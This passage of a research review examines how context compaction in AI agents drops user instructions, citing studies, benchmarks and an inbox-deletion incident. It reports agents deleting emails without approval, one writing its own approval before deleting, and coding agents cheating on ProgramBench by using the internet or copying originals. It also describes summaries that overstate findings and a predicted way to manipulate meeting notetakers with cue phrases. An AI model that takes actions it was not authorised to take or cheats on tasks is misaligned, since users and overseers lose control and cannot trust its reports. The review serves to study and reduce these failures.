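Losing the first instruction also wouldn't explain why the agent kept going after Yue wrote "Do not do that". That message was new, and OpenClaw keeps recent messages intact when it compacts. Her messages may have waited in a queue while the agent finished what it was doing. PC Gamer cites a user who told Yue that a plain "stop" aborts the current task, and that she might need to send it several times if more tasks are queued. She had never sent "stop" on its own. PC Gamer finds this odd enough to question whether the incident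 was real, but people often miss obvious options when they panic.

### How compaction works

A model has no memory between requests, so the agent's software sends the conversation again each time. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) describes this process in Pi, a coding agent whose summary prompt OpenClaw also uses. Each request contains the system prompt, descriptions of the tools, all earlier messages and everything the tools have returned. If the total exceeds the context window, the request fails. An agent that reads an inbox adds every email to this history, so it can fill the window even if its user has written only one sentence.

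The software therefore compacts the history before it gets too long. If H is the history, ℓ(H) its length in tokens and L the size of the context window, compaction starts when

ℓ(H) ≥ αL

where α is a fraction that the developers choose. With a window of 128,000 tokens and α = 0.8, it starts at 102,400 tokens. Some software also accepts a fixed number of tokens, as UK AISI's *Compaction* explains in the manual for Inspect, the institute's software for testing models.

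Next, the software sends the history to a model and asks for a summary. The wording of this request varies. The default prompt from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asks for anything that would help continue the task, such as its current state and next steps. Pi's prompt prescribes headings, including one for constraints and preferences that the user mentioned. The model can write "(none)" under that heading.

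The summary then replaces the older part of the history. On the next turn, the model receives the summary, any recent messages the software kept, and the user's new message. If the summary describes an inbox cleanup without mentioning approval, and the user writes "keep going", neither text includes an instruction to wait.

A model can easily leave out such an instruction when it summarises. @IT's *「100万トークンはAIのコンテキストを腐らせる」 Claude Codeを賢く保つ5つの選択肢と使い分け方* (2026) reports two reasons that Anthropic gives for bad automatic summaries. The model can't predict what the user will want next, a difficulty that Haverbeck and colleagues also analysed for the cache, and it writes the summary when the history is longest, which is when models perform worst. An instruction to wait may be especially easy to lose, because obeying it produces no completed work for the summary to describe.

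Some instructions are safer because they are stored outside the conversation. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that the contents of MEMORY.md, a file of standing notes, effectively survive compaction. Yue had given the approval rule in the chat instead. The agent told her afterwards that it had added the rule to the file.

### A controlled version of the incident

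In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction can cause this kind of failure. They gave an agent a mailbox of 460 emails, mostly from the Enron collection, totalling about 157,000 tokens. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The user asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, but added, "don't act until I tell you to". The delete tool itself did not require approval. A script played the user and kept telling the agent to continue, but never authorised a deletion.

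Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it with Pi's prompt. Wang and colleagues did this 20 times, then continued from each summary five times, using a different phrase each time, such as "Continue." or "Go on.", for a total of 100 sessions. They ran another 100 sessions from the same summaries and mailboxes, but restated the constraint in the first message after compaction.

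The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted at least one email in 30 of the 100 sessions. When the user restated the constraint, it did so in 13 of 100. In one of the 30 sessions, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten emails.

The constraint was still in the summary in 25 of the 100 sessions without a restatement. Of the 30 sessions with deletions, 28 had lost it, which gives these rates:

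| Constraint in the summary | Sessions | Sessions with a deletion | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 25 | 2 | 8% |
| Missing | 75 | 28 | 37% |

The agent was nearly five times as likely to delete something when the constraint was missing. Even then it deleted nothing in 47 of 75 sessions, perhaps because many summaries still described the task as making suggestions.

These rates are less certain than 100 sessions would suggest. Five sessions share each summary, so the 25 sessions with the constraint come from only about five summaries. The 100 sessions before compaction are also 20 histories that the researchers counted five times each. Zero deletions in 20 histories is compatible with a true deletion rate of up to about 14% (one-sided 95% limit).

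Another weakness of the before-and-after comparison is that an agent that has read most of an inbox may be readier to act than one that has just started, even without compaction. The sessions with the restated constraint are better evidence, since they differ from the others only in that sentence. Restoring it cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so its absence probably caused the deletions in more than half of the 30.

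Forgetting can't explain the remaining 13, because the constraint was in the user's latest message. In one case, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails.

The experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible, but it can't show what happened in her inbox. It may have used a different model from hers, and nobody in the experiment told the agent to stop.

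### Five kinds of side constraint

The inbox test uses one instruction and one model, so Wang and colleagues built a larger set of tests, called CONPACT, to see how general the problem is. It tests side constraints, which they define as instructions that govern how to carry out a task and continue to apply on later turns. In "Email Sarah and tell her I'll be late, but from now on show me drafts before you send anything", the task is to tell Sarah, and the side constraint is to show drafts before sending, which also applies to later emails.

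| Type | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent may do | Draft emails, but never send them |
| Information | What it may reveal or pass on | Never include the user's name |
| Process | How it reaches an answer | Search the web before answering |
| Preference | Which of several valid answers it picks | Use metric units |
| Output | The form of the reply | Use only bullet points |

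The researchers wrote 15 constraints, three of each type, and inserted each one into 50 histories from each of three sources. WildChat contains ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, Hermes Agent contains work by a tool-using agent, and OpenResearcher contains long web research sessions. The histories were about 100,000 tokens long. In the main test, the constraint came at the end of the user's first message and began "For the rest of this session".

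CONPACT measures retention and compliance. Retention is the share of constraints still present after compaction, in any wording. GPT-5.4 judged retention and agreed with a human annotator on all 50 examples the annotator checked. Compliance is whether a model then behaves as the constraint requires. In the main test, gpt-oss-120b received the compacted history and a new request, and chose between a response that obeyed the constraint and one that broke it.

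A model can pick the right response without knowing the constraint. With the full history but no constraint in it, gpt-oss-120b chose the compliant response 46–51% of the time, depending on the source. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate effective retention, which corrects for this:

ER = (c_comp − c_none) / (c_best − c_none)

Here c_comp is compliance after compaction, c_none is compliance when the history never contained the constraint, and c_best is compliance when the researchers add the constraint after the summary, just before the request. A value of 1 means the model complies as often as if it had just read the constraint, and 0 means the constraint no longer has any effect.

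For example, gpt-oss-120b used Pi's prompt to summarize the Hermes Agent histories. Compliance was 46.1% without the constraint, 60.7% after compaction and 98.4% with the constraint added back. Effective retention was therefore (60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1) = 14.6 / 52.3, or about 28%.

Even with the full history, the model complied only 65.1% of the time when the constraint was about 100,000 tokens back, so compaction should not be blamed for the other 72%. Compaction lowered compliance by 4.4 points, to 60.7%. The other 33 points of the gap to 98.4% were already present with the full history. Two smaller models did better with summaries than with full histories. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for instance, complied 45.7% of the time with the full history and 59.8% with a summary, which suggests that it made little use of an instruction so far back.

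Compaction reduced compliance much more in a test of six of the constraints where gpt-oss-120b wrote its own responses and could call tools. Compliance was 73.4% with the full history and 31.8% after compaction, excluding responses that the judge could not classify. This test is closer to an agent's real work than a choice between two answers, so the small drop in the multiple-choice test probably understates the risk.

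### How often constraints survived

These are the retention rates for the methods in the main test:

| Method | Hermes Agent | OpenResearcher | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
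| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

Wang and colleagues report an average of 17%, but results differ widely between models. GPT-5.4-mini, the only proprietary model that wrote summaries, averages about 50%, while all the other methods together average about 6%. GPT-5.4-mini also had longer histories, of about 220,000 tokens, and fewer tests per source, so the comparison isn't exact.

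LLMLingua-2, which deletes words instead of writing a summary, scored zeros partly because of its settings. The researchers limited its output to 500 tokens to roughly match the length of the summaries. That kept only about 0.5% of the text, whereas Pan and colleagues kept about a third of the text in the meeting transcripts they tested. Few single sentences would survive such a cut, so the result doesn't show how well the method keeps constraints at its usual settings.

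GPT-5.4-mini's range, from 6.7% to 98.0%, comes from a single prompt, Pi's, whose heading for constraints worked very well on research sessions and badly on WildChat. One likely reason is that the researchers built each WildChat history by joining separate conversations on similar topics, an average of 128 even at 100,000 tokens. A model could reasonably assume that an instruction from the first conversation no longer applies, although the words "for the rest of this session" suggest that it does. However, the open models also lost most constraints in the 100,000-token OpenResearcher histories, which are single sessions.

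When a constraint is inserted into a finished history, the assistant's later replies often break it because they were written without it. A model summarising dozens of paragraph-long replies then has some reason to think that a rule requiring bullet points no longer applies.

The researchers therefore also tested 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues (requests and bug reports on a software project's page), along with records of coding agents working on those issues. The agents had these constraints from the start. Most methods kept more of them than of the inserted ones, partly because the agents sometimes repeated a constraint as they worked. But the best method, gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt, kept only 28.6% of them.

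Losing these natural constraints seems to have mattered less. After compaction, the model chose the compliant response in 80–86% of cases, compared with 93–98% when it had the constraint right before the question. With LLMLingua-2, which kept only 0.8% of the constraints, the model still complied in 80.2% of cases. It may have inferred some of the constraints from the work already done, or the compliant response may have been the one it would have chosen anyway. Wang and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because the constraints influenced every version of the work.

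Most of the results come from open-weight models, some of them small. Testing GPT-5.4-mini alone cost about $800, and the researchers considered it too expensive to test newer models near the limits of their million-token context windows. Evidence on frontier models comes from separate work on long coding tasks.

### Length, position, repetition and wording

Retention depended heavily on the length of the history. It reached about 90% with Hermes Agent histories of 10,000 tokens but fell as the histories grew. The summaries hardly grew with them. With Pi's prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 533 tokens about a history of 10,000 tokens and 631 about one of 100,000, so each part of the longer history got far less space. This suggests that agents should compact earlier, but they would then have to compact more often, and each new summary could lose the instruction. The experiment measured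 only single compactions.

Constraints near the end of the history were retained more often. With the same model and prompt, retention on Hermes Agent was 36% for constraints in the first user message, 57% in the middle and 80% in the last message. Wang and colleagues think this is because the request for a summary comes right after the history, so later constraints are closer to it. The results of halving the histories to 50,000 tokens fit this explanation. Retention rose by 23 points for constraints at the start and 13 in the middle, but by only 1 at the end, where the distance to the request had barely changed.

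In an inbox cleanup, the user's instruction comes before most of the emails, where it is less likely to be retained. Repeating the instruction helps. On WildChat, retention rose quickly between one and ten repetitions and levelled off at about 30. Few users would repeat an instruction that often, but software could do it for them.

More emphatic wording helped up to a point. On Hermes Agent with Pi's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 24.4% of plainly worded constraints. Adding "For the rest of this session" raised this to 36.3%, and "This is an important constraint" raised it to 38.3%. Using both gave 37.1%, about the same as either phrase alone. Averaged over the three sources, preferences tended to be kept most often and process constraints least often, but even preferences reached only 36% with this model and prompt.

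Developers can also change the prompt that requests the summary. The researchers asked the model to preserve every lasting constraint and state it explicitly, by adding two sentences to Anthropic's prompt. On WildChat, retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but both models still lost most of the constraints.

### Storing constraints outside the summary

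Wang and colleagues propose storing constraints separately, so that they don't depend on the summary. Each time the user writes a message, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks it for instructions that should last. The model also receives the assistant's previous message, which helps it interpret phrases such as "do that going forward". It adds any new constraint to a list as a single sentence, and the software attaches the list to the summary after compaction. This requires no change to the model that writes the summary or the one that does the work.

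The list contained 93.7% of the constraints on Hermes Agent, 95.1% on OpenResearcher and 90.3% on WildChat. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93.4% and 96.3%, within about two percentage points of the best possible result. The extractor works well because it reads each message by itself, when the instruction is still new, rather than having to find the instruction later among 100,000 tokens. Processing the user's messages in a 100,000-token history took at most about 13 seconds.

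The test was fairly easy in one respect, because each constraint in the main setting included the phrase "for the rest of this session" and the extractor is prompted to look for instructions that last. It is also prompted to skip instructions about the current task and discard doubtful cases. Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" was part of a request about one inbox, so the extractor might have skipped it. Testing the extractor on the inbox task would have answered this, but Wang and colleagues report no such test.

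They also don't report how often the extractor records something the user never meant as a lasting rule. If it recorded a joke or a passing remark as a constraint, that error would return to the agent's context after every compaction. The published procedure adds new constraints and skips duplicates, but has no step for deleting old ones. If Yue had approved the deletions and compaction had then dropped her approval, the list would still include the instruction to wait. Waiting for approval again would be annoying, but safer than deleting the emails without it.

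The extractor also can't make an agent obey a constraint. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions even though the user had just restated the constraint. A list attached to the summary gives the agent much the same reminder. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that keeping a constraint in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. For deletions, it would be safer if the delete tool required the user's confirmation, because that check works whether or not the agent remembers the instruction.

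## What coding agents leave out when they summarise their own work

The main finding of *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is that an agent can do well on a long task even after its summaries have lost some of the rules for doing it. The study tested frontier models on tasks that take hours. Wang and colleagues had mostly compacted existing records, once each, whereas the agents in this study filled the context window with their own work and often compacted it many times in one run.

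Most coding sessions end before compaction starts, but *TraceLab* (2026), a study of how coding agents use computing resources, found at least one compaction in 4.5% of Claude sessions and 18.4% of sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Codex shows users a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

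### Models, tasks and methods

Salle and colleagues ran every test in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, so that differences in the surrounding software could not affect the comparison. Their abstract mentions three models, but their introduction adds a fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They report its scores only for PaperBench, where it rarely compacted its context. They left out its ProgramBench scores because it cheated in most of those runs, and they never ran it on PostTrainBench. The main comparison therefore covers Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, and GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a window of 400,000.

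In PaperBench, an agent must write code that reproduces the results of a machine-learning paper. The researchers used three of the benchmark's 20 papers. In ProgramBench, the agent must rebuild a program from scratch; it can run the original but can't see the source code. The main tests used two file managers. In PostTrainBench, the agent has ten hours on one graphics processor to improve a small language model by training it further.

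The five compaction methods all include a summary. This table compares their PaperBench scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, when compaction started at 160,000 tokens:

| Method | What the software does | PaperBench score compared with self-summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-summarisation | Has the working model summarise the history, then starts afresh from the summary | – |
| Tool-output pruning | Also clears older tool results, keeping about 40,000 tokens of recent ones | Close for every model |
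| Filesystem offloading | Also saves the full history in a file and puts its location in the summary | Close for Opus and GPT-5.4; GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 |
| Discarding reasoning | Removes the model's older written reasoning before the summary | GPT-5.4 fell from 0.59 to 0.43; no drop for the other two |
| Small-model summarisation | Has Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary | Similar for Opus; GPT-5.3-Codex lost 0.20, ending at 0.18, and GPT-5.4 lost 0.16, ending at 0.43 |

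No method clearly beat self-summarisation on any of the three benchmarks, not even filesystem offloading, which in principle loses no information. But an agent has to open the saved file to benefit from it, and it has little reason to do so if it doesn't know something is missing.

### Task scores at different thresholds

The researchers also varied the number of tokens at which compaction starts, from 160,000 to 380,000. At the lowest setting, Opus compacted about five times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. At the highest setting, none averaged more than two.

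Opus and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above, where it matched the other models. Its ProgramBench scores were mostly flat, and the PostTrainBench results varied too much to show a trend.

These thresholds are only 16–38% of a million-token window, whereas agent software usually waits until the window is 90–95% full before compacting. The results suggest that compacting early does little harm to the two newer models' scores, but they don't cover compaction near a full window. Each PaperBench average also rests on about six runs, two per task, so a modest loss could easily go unnoticed.

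The drop for GPT-5.3-Codex is large, but compaction may not have caused all of it. A few very long runs, in which the agent kept repeating the same tests and rereading files, account for much of its high average number of compactions. Some of those compactions may have resulted from the agent's difficulties.

### Summaries written by a cheaper model

Having Haiku write the summaries directly tests whether cheaper compaction hurts performance. The two OpenAI models' PaperBench scores fell by 16 and 20 points, while the change in Opus's score was within the margin of error. Salle and colleagues suggest that the difference might arise because Haiku and Opus both come from Anthropic, but they couldn't test this with only one small model and three papers.

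*Recursive Language Models* (2025) used the cheaper GPT-5-nano to summarise for GPT-5 and found comparable performance on 20 sample questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a research benchmark. The source material for those questions exists from the start, whereas a coding agent has to summarise work it has just produced.

Both studies compared task scores, so neither shows whether a cheaper model drops more rules. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) told several models to shorten 20 sets of developer-written agent configuration files by half and keep every safety rule word for word. GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest model, kept 52% of the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 53% and Claude Opus 4.7 kept 45%, so bigger models did not reliably keep more. The scoring may hide some differences, because the researchers cut off any output beyond the length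 limit before counting the rules.

According to OpenCode's documentation, the session's own model writes the summary unless the user chooses another, so a cheaper model isn't usually the reason an instruction disappears from a session.

### Rules missing from the summaries

To prevent cheating, ProgramBench forbids the agent from copying the original program into its submission or using the internet, and requires it to write an original implementation. These rules appear only in the first message. In this setup, the summary replaced the whole history, including that message, so the agent no longer saw any rule that the summary left out.

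The first summary lacked 0.92 of the three rules on average. By the tenth compaction the figure was 1.93, and by the thirtieth it was 2.65. OpenCode's request for a summary had explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The models differed widely:

| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one | Average number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
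| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

These figures include a third ProgramBench task, which the researchers had excluded from the score comparison because agents cheated on it so often.

The model writes each new summary from the previous one and the work done since, so a dropped rule does not return and losses can build up. Zerhoudi and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeatedly shortened configuration files with Sonnet 4.6. The share of safety rules remaining fell from 53% after one round to 10% after five.

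But part of the rise from 0.92 to 2.65 may come from the mix of models. Each average covers only the runs that reached that many compactions. Opus kept the most rules and compacted less often than the other two, so the GPT models probably make up most of the runs in the later averages. The GPT models were already losing more than one rule at the first compaction.

Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each summary contained the rules. One of the researchers checked 110 summaries without seeing the model's verdicts, and agreement was high, with kappa between 0.80 and 0.96 for the three rules. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the model found a rule that the researcher didn't, so summaries may omit the rules slightly more often than the model's verdicts suggest.

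Other agents' software might have avoided this failure. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of 11 coding agents, describes two that preserve the user's own words. Mistral Vibe adds earlier user messages back alongside the summary, and Hermes keeps the first three messages. Either design would probably have preserved the ProgramBench rules. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a similar study, found only one agent, Gemini CLI, that checks its own compaction.

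### What developers' instructions lost

The three benchmarks have a fixed goal and no user who changes or adds instructions. To see what compaction loses when a person is directing the work, Salle and colleagues took 44 real coding sessions from *SWE-chat*. Claude Sonnet 5 listed 269 constraints that developers had stated before a compaction and that still applied, then checked each one against the next summary.

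The summaries kept 81% of the constraints. Feature requirements, which describe what to build, were the largest group, and the summaries kept 93.8% of them. But they dropped 35.9% of process instructions, which describe how the agent should work, such as pausing for review between phases. Yue had asked for something similar from her email agent. The summaries also dropped 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as "don't touch X".

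Overall retention was far higher than the 17% average that Wang and colleagues reported, but they tested only side constraints, whereas the *SWE-chat* figure also counts product requirements. Retention was about 64% for process instructions and scope exclusions, the types most similar to side constraints. The *SWE-chat* sessions also came from people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while most of Wang and colleagues' summaries came from open models.

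There were only 39 process instructions, and the summaries dropped 14 of them. The 95% confidence interval for that drop rate is about 23% to 52%, compared with about 3% to 13% for feature requirements. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although the intervals are somewhat too narrow because several constraints often come from the same session and share one summary.

A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was stricter and put the overall loss at 24.5%. It disagreed with Sonnet on about 11% of the constraints but found the same broad pattern, with feature requirements lost least often. Baumann and colleagues point out that the developers in *SWE-chat* are early adopters and may not be typical of people who use coding agents, which neither judge can correct for.

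### Whether agents broke the missing rules

Salle and colleagues state in their main text that cheating on ProgramBench began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why it started. Their appendix supports this mainly for Opus, which broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 violating runs. The two GPT models did so in only 1 of their 21 violating runs. In 15 of those runs, the first violation followed a summary that no longer contained the rule the model broke.

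That is weak evidence that the omissions caused the violations, because these models' summaries almost always lacked most of the rules. Even a violation at a random moment would usually have followed a summary that lacked the rule. The researchers therefore compared what happened after summaries with and without each rule, using 60 runs that had no violation before the first compaction. They counted each pairing of a compaction with a rule as one case. Agents went on to break the rule in 23 of 3,940 cases where the summary had dropped it (0.6%) and in 3 of 1,040 where the summary had kept it (0.3%).

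The rate doubled, but with only 26 violations, a difference this large could easily be chance (p = 0.33). All 26 involved the ban on internet access. The comparison also pools models that follow rules at very different rates and may differ in how readily they cheat.

The *SWE-chat* sessions provide equally weak evidence in the same direction. Among constraints that became relevant again after compaction, agents violated 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 that it had kept (19%). For process instructions alone, the counts were 4 of 7 and 3 of 19, a large gap in a very small sample. Agents violated none of the six dropped scope exclusions that became relevant again. About half of all dropped constraints never became relevant again, so their loss had no observed effect.

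The inbox experiment remains better evidence that a lost instruction can change what an agent does, because only the restated instruction differed. Salle and colleagues compared cases that also differed in other ways.

They also recalculated the scores on ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The ordinary scores stayed within 0.07 of the task average however often the agents had compacted. The adjusted scores were 0.03 below that average in runs with no compaction and 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more. A benchmark that ignores rules can therefore miss cheating. The adjusted scores can't show that compaction caused the cheating, because a longer run also gives an agent more time to cheat, and no group contained more than three violating runs per model.

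### Work in files, instructions in the conversation

Salle and colleagues attribute the steady task scores to where the information is kept. They call current benchmarks compaction-friendly because the goal is fixed and most of what the agent needs is on disk. A summary that leaves out the details of a half-written function does little harm, because the agent can read the file. But if the summary leaves out "no internet access", the agent can't look the rule up, because no file in the project contains it.

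Relying on summaries can hurt an agent much more on some tasks than on others. Salle and colleagues cite an experiment in *Recursive Language Models* in which an agent that relied on summaries scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus but only 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of the input.

Agents can recover their work from files, which explains why omissions from summaries barely affect scores. It doesn't explain why summaries drop instructions about method more often than requirements for the product. If the summarising model chose details based on what the agent could look up later, it could safely leave out requirements already built into the code, but it keeps those. Salle and colleagues suggest that the model writes down what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without the instructions about method, though perhaps not correctly. This explanation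 fits the results, but they didn't test it.

Claude Code also treats files and conversation differently. According to Anthropic, after compaction the software rereads up to five recently modified files and reloads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions in the project's main folder. An instruction given only in the conversation can be lost, so Anthropic advises users to add it to CLAUDE.md. The model may still not follow the instruction. For anything that must happen at a fixed point, such as a check before every commit, Anthropic recommends a hook, a command that the software runs whatever the model does.

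Zerhoudi and colleagues propose protecting rules with software that sorts the lines of an agent's instructions and notes by type, keeps the safety rules unchanged and shortens the rest. When it halved the text, it kept every rule its classifier had recognised, but this result excludes any rules the classifier missed.

Safety rules are harder to recognise when they are phrased as plain statements rather than commands. GPT-5.4-mini identified all 50 safety rules in a test when they were phrased as commands, but only 62% when they were phrased as statements such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". It identified 90% of the statements when asked instead whether removing the line could make some action unsafe.

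## Tentative remarks in summaries of meetings, messages and research

Summaries can drop hedges as well as rules. For example, "We could aim for Friday" can become "Draft due Friday", which an agent can put straight into a calendar.

There appears to be no published study of how often a single summary turns a tentative date into a deadline, whether in meeting notes, email summaries or lists of action items (tasks that someone has agreed to do). Researchers have recorded this error in meeting assistants and measured similar changes in summaries of science and medicine, so some tentative dates probably do become deadlines.

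### Meeting notes

The closest description comes from *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), which looks for failures in AI meeting assistants and sorts them into types. In "overstated decision finality", the assistant presents a tentative discussion as a decision. In "fabricated action items", it infers tasks, commitments or due dates from general discussion although nobody assigned them. Entering "Draft due Friday" after the manager's remark would be a fabricated action item. Because the method searches for failures, its cases would not show how often they happen in everyday use.

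*Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) includes the rule "Proposals are not decisions" in its guidelines for checking machine-written minutes. Annotators mark a decision as unsupported if someone in the meeting only proposed it. But they give the same verdict to any other claim that the transcript doesn't support, so a score based on these verdicts can't show how many errors were proposals reported as decisions.

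*GADR* (2026) tests ways of turning transcripts into architecture decision records, short documents that explain choices in a software design. On five real meetings, a model given instructions but no examples sometimes recorded passing comments as decisions. In a separate evaluation, students agreed with the extracted decision in 52 of 55 cases, but they were assessing their own projects, and their familiarity with the work may have biased them.

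Standard quality scores would probably not reveal that a summary had made a tentative date firm. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference written by a person, so it barely falls when a single word changes from "could" to "will". *Is my Meeting Summary Good?* (Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp, 2024) compared such scores with errors that people had found in 170 meeting summaries. A useful score should fall when a summary misrepresents the meeting, so its correlation with this kind of error should be negative. The correlation was 0.13 for ROUGE-1 and 0.01 for BERTScore, which compares meaning rather than exact words.

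A language model can check summaries too, but it also makes mistakes. In *What's Wrong?* (2024), the same researchers had GPT-4 Turbo look for nine types of error. None was specifically about tentative remarks, but misstating one would probably count as misrepresentation. At best, the model correctly judged whether a summary contained misrepresentation in 73.5% of cases, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 62%.

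Newer systems still often assign action items to the wrong person. Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *OSynth*, generated 570 hours of artificial meetings from a hidden record of each invented organisation's projects, decisions and tasks. A system built around GPT-5.5 assigned action items to the right person 48.5% of the time when given only a meeting's audio, and 69.0% when also given slides, emails and samples of the speakers' voices. A system built on Gemini models rose from 6.9% to 63.0%. These scores don't measure whether anyone agreed to a task or when it was due, but researchers could use the hidden record to plant tentative dates in the meetings and count how many became deadlines. The team behind *OSynth* works at Otter.ai, which makes meeting-note software, and real meetings may be harder or easier than generated ones.

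Models have also made mistakes with deadlines that the source states firmly. *Scholarly Wikidata* (2024) found that 28% of the deadlines Claude 3 extracted from one conference series' websites were correct, and 7% of those from another series. Claude 3 invented some dates and confused others, such as the deadlines for posters and full papers. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time. Both models are old, and neither result concerns hedges, but the errors show that a wrong deadline in a summary doesn't necessarily come from leaving out a hedge.

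### "Action item" as a cue phrase

A summariser may also rely on phrases that usually mark a commitment. In *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, Evron and Schneier (2025) predict that people will learn to exploit this. They expect speakers to say "key takeaway" and "action item", repeat short statements, and speak early or when the topic changes, so that the automated notes present their view as the important one. Many note-taking tools produce sections with headings such as "Action Items", and the essay argues that these tools are more likely to include a remark that echoes a heading.

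This is plausible, but the essay's phrase "Research confirms this" overstates the evidence. Evron and Schneier don't name the studies in their text and report no test of their own. They describe findings that models trained to reconstruct summary-like sentences give such sentences too much weight, and that models favour the start of news articles and the start and end of transcripts. They add that models can't reliably tell embedded instructions from ordinary content. As described, none of these findings measures what happens when someone in a meeting says "action item".

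The phrase "action item" is a useful cue, since people who say it usually do want to assign a task. It becomes a shortcut if the model records a task when someone says "that could be an action item, but let's decide next week". As one defence, Evron and Schneier suggest that summarisers give such phrases less weight. That might reduce manipulation, but it could also make the software miss tasks that people had assigned.

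### Broader claims in summaries of research

The best evidence on single summaries comes from summaries of scientific papers. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the source texts, 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals, to look for conclusions broader than those in the source.

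Suppose a study reports that 60% of patients benefited from a drug. A summary could broaden this in three ways:

- "Patients benefit from the drug" is a generic claim, which no longer says how many patients.
- "60% of patients benefit from the drug" keeps the number but changes the past tense to the present, so the claim is no longer only about the people in the study.
- "Doctors should prescribe the drug" turns a finding into a recommendation.

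Two researchers coded a text as "generalised" if its conclusions included at least one of these forms, and as "restricted" otherwise. A third coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models. Agreement was high, with kappa between 0.79 and 0.95. The researchers judged only whether a summary went beyond its source, not whether a broad claim was true or justified.

Their main measure is the number of summaries with a generalised conclusion minus the number of source texts with one. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries after a plain request, so its overgeneralisation rate was 45%. These are the rates for the four models that received all three prompts in the later round of tests:

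| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69% | 56% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 48% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 19% | 4% |

The 26% to 73% range in the paper's abstract covers the first three models and all three prompts. Claude did much better, and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 20% with the plain request.

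Asking for accuracy made most of the models tested more likely to generalise conclusions, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Across the models tested with it, the accuracy prompt increased the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this. The prompt also didn't define inaccuracy, so it gave a model no particular reason to keep "benefited" instead of "benefit".

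The models also did worse than human experts. The researchers compared summaries of the full articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those in NEJM Journal Watch, which experts write for other experts. The odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts. If 20% of the human summaries had contained one, for instance, about 55% of the models' summaries would have. Press officers or journalists might have been less careful than these experts.

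These figures don't show how often tentative dates become deadlines, because the coding measures how broad a claim is rather than how certain it sounds. "The drug may help patients" counts as generalised despite the hedge. The closest match to a new deadline is a finding that becomes a recommendation, which was rare. Among the four older models, for which the researchers report this change separately, it happened in 1.5–3% of summaries after a plain request, and the opposite change happened in 2–5%.

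### Lost hedges in newer models

Developers have since replaced all ten models, and there appears to be no direct replication with models from 2026. Two studies from that year come closer to measuring whether a model keeps a hedge when it rewrites a text.

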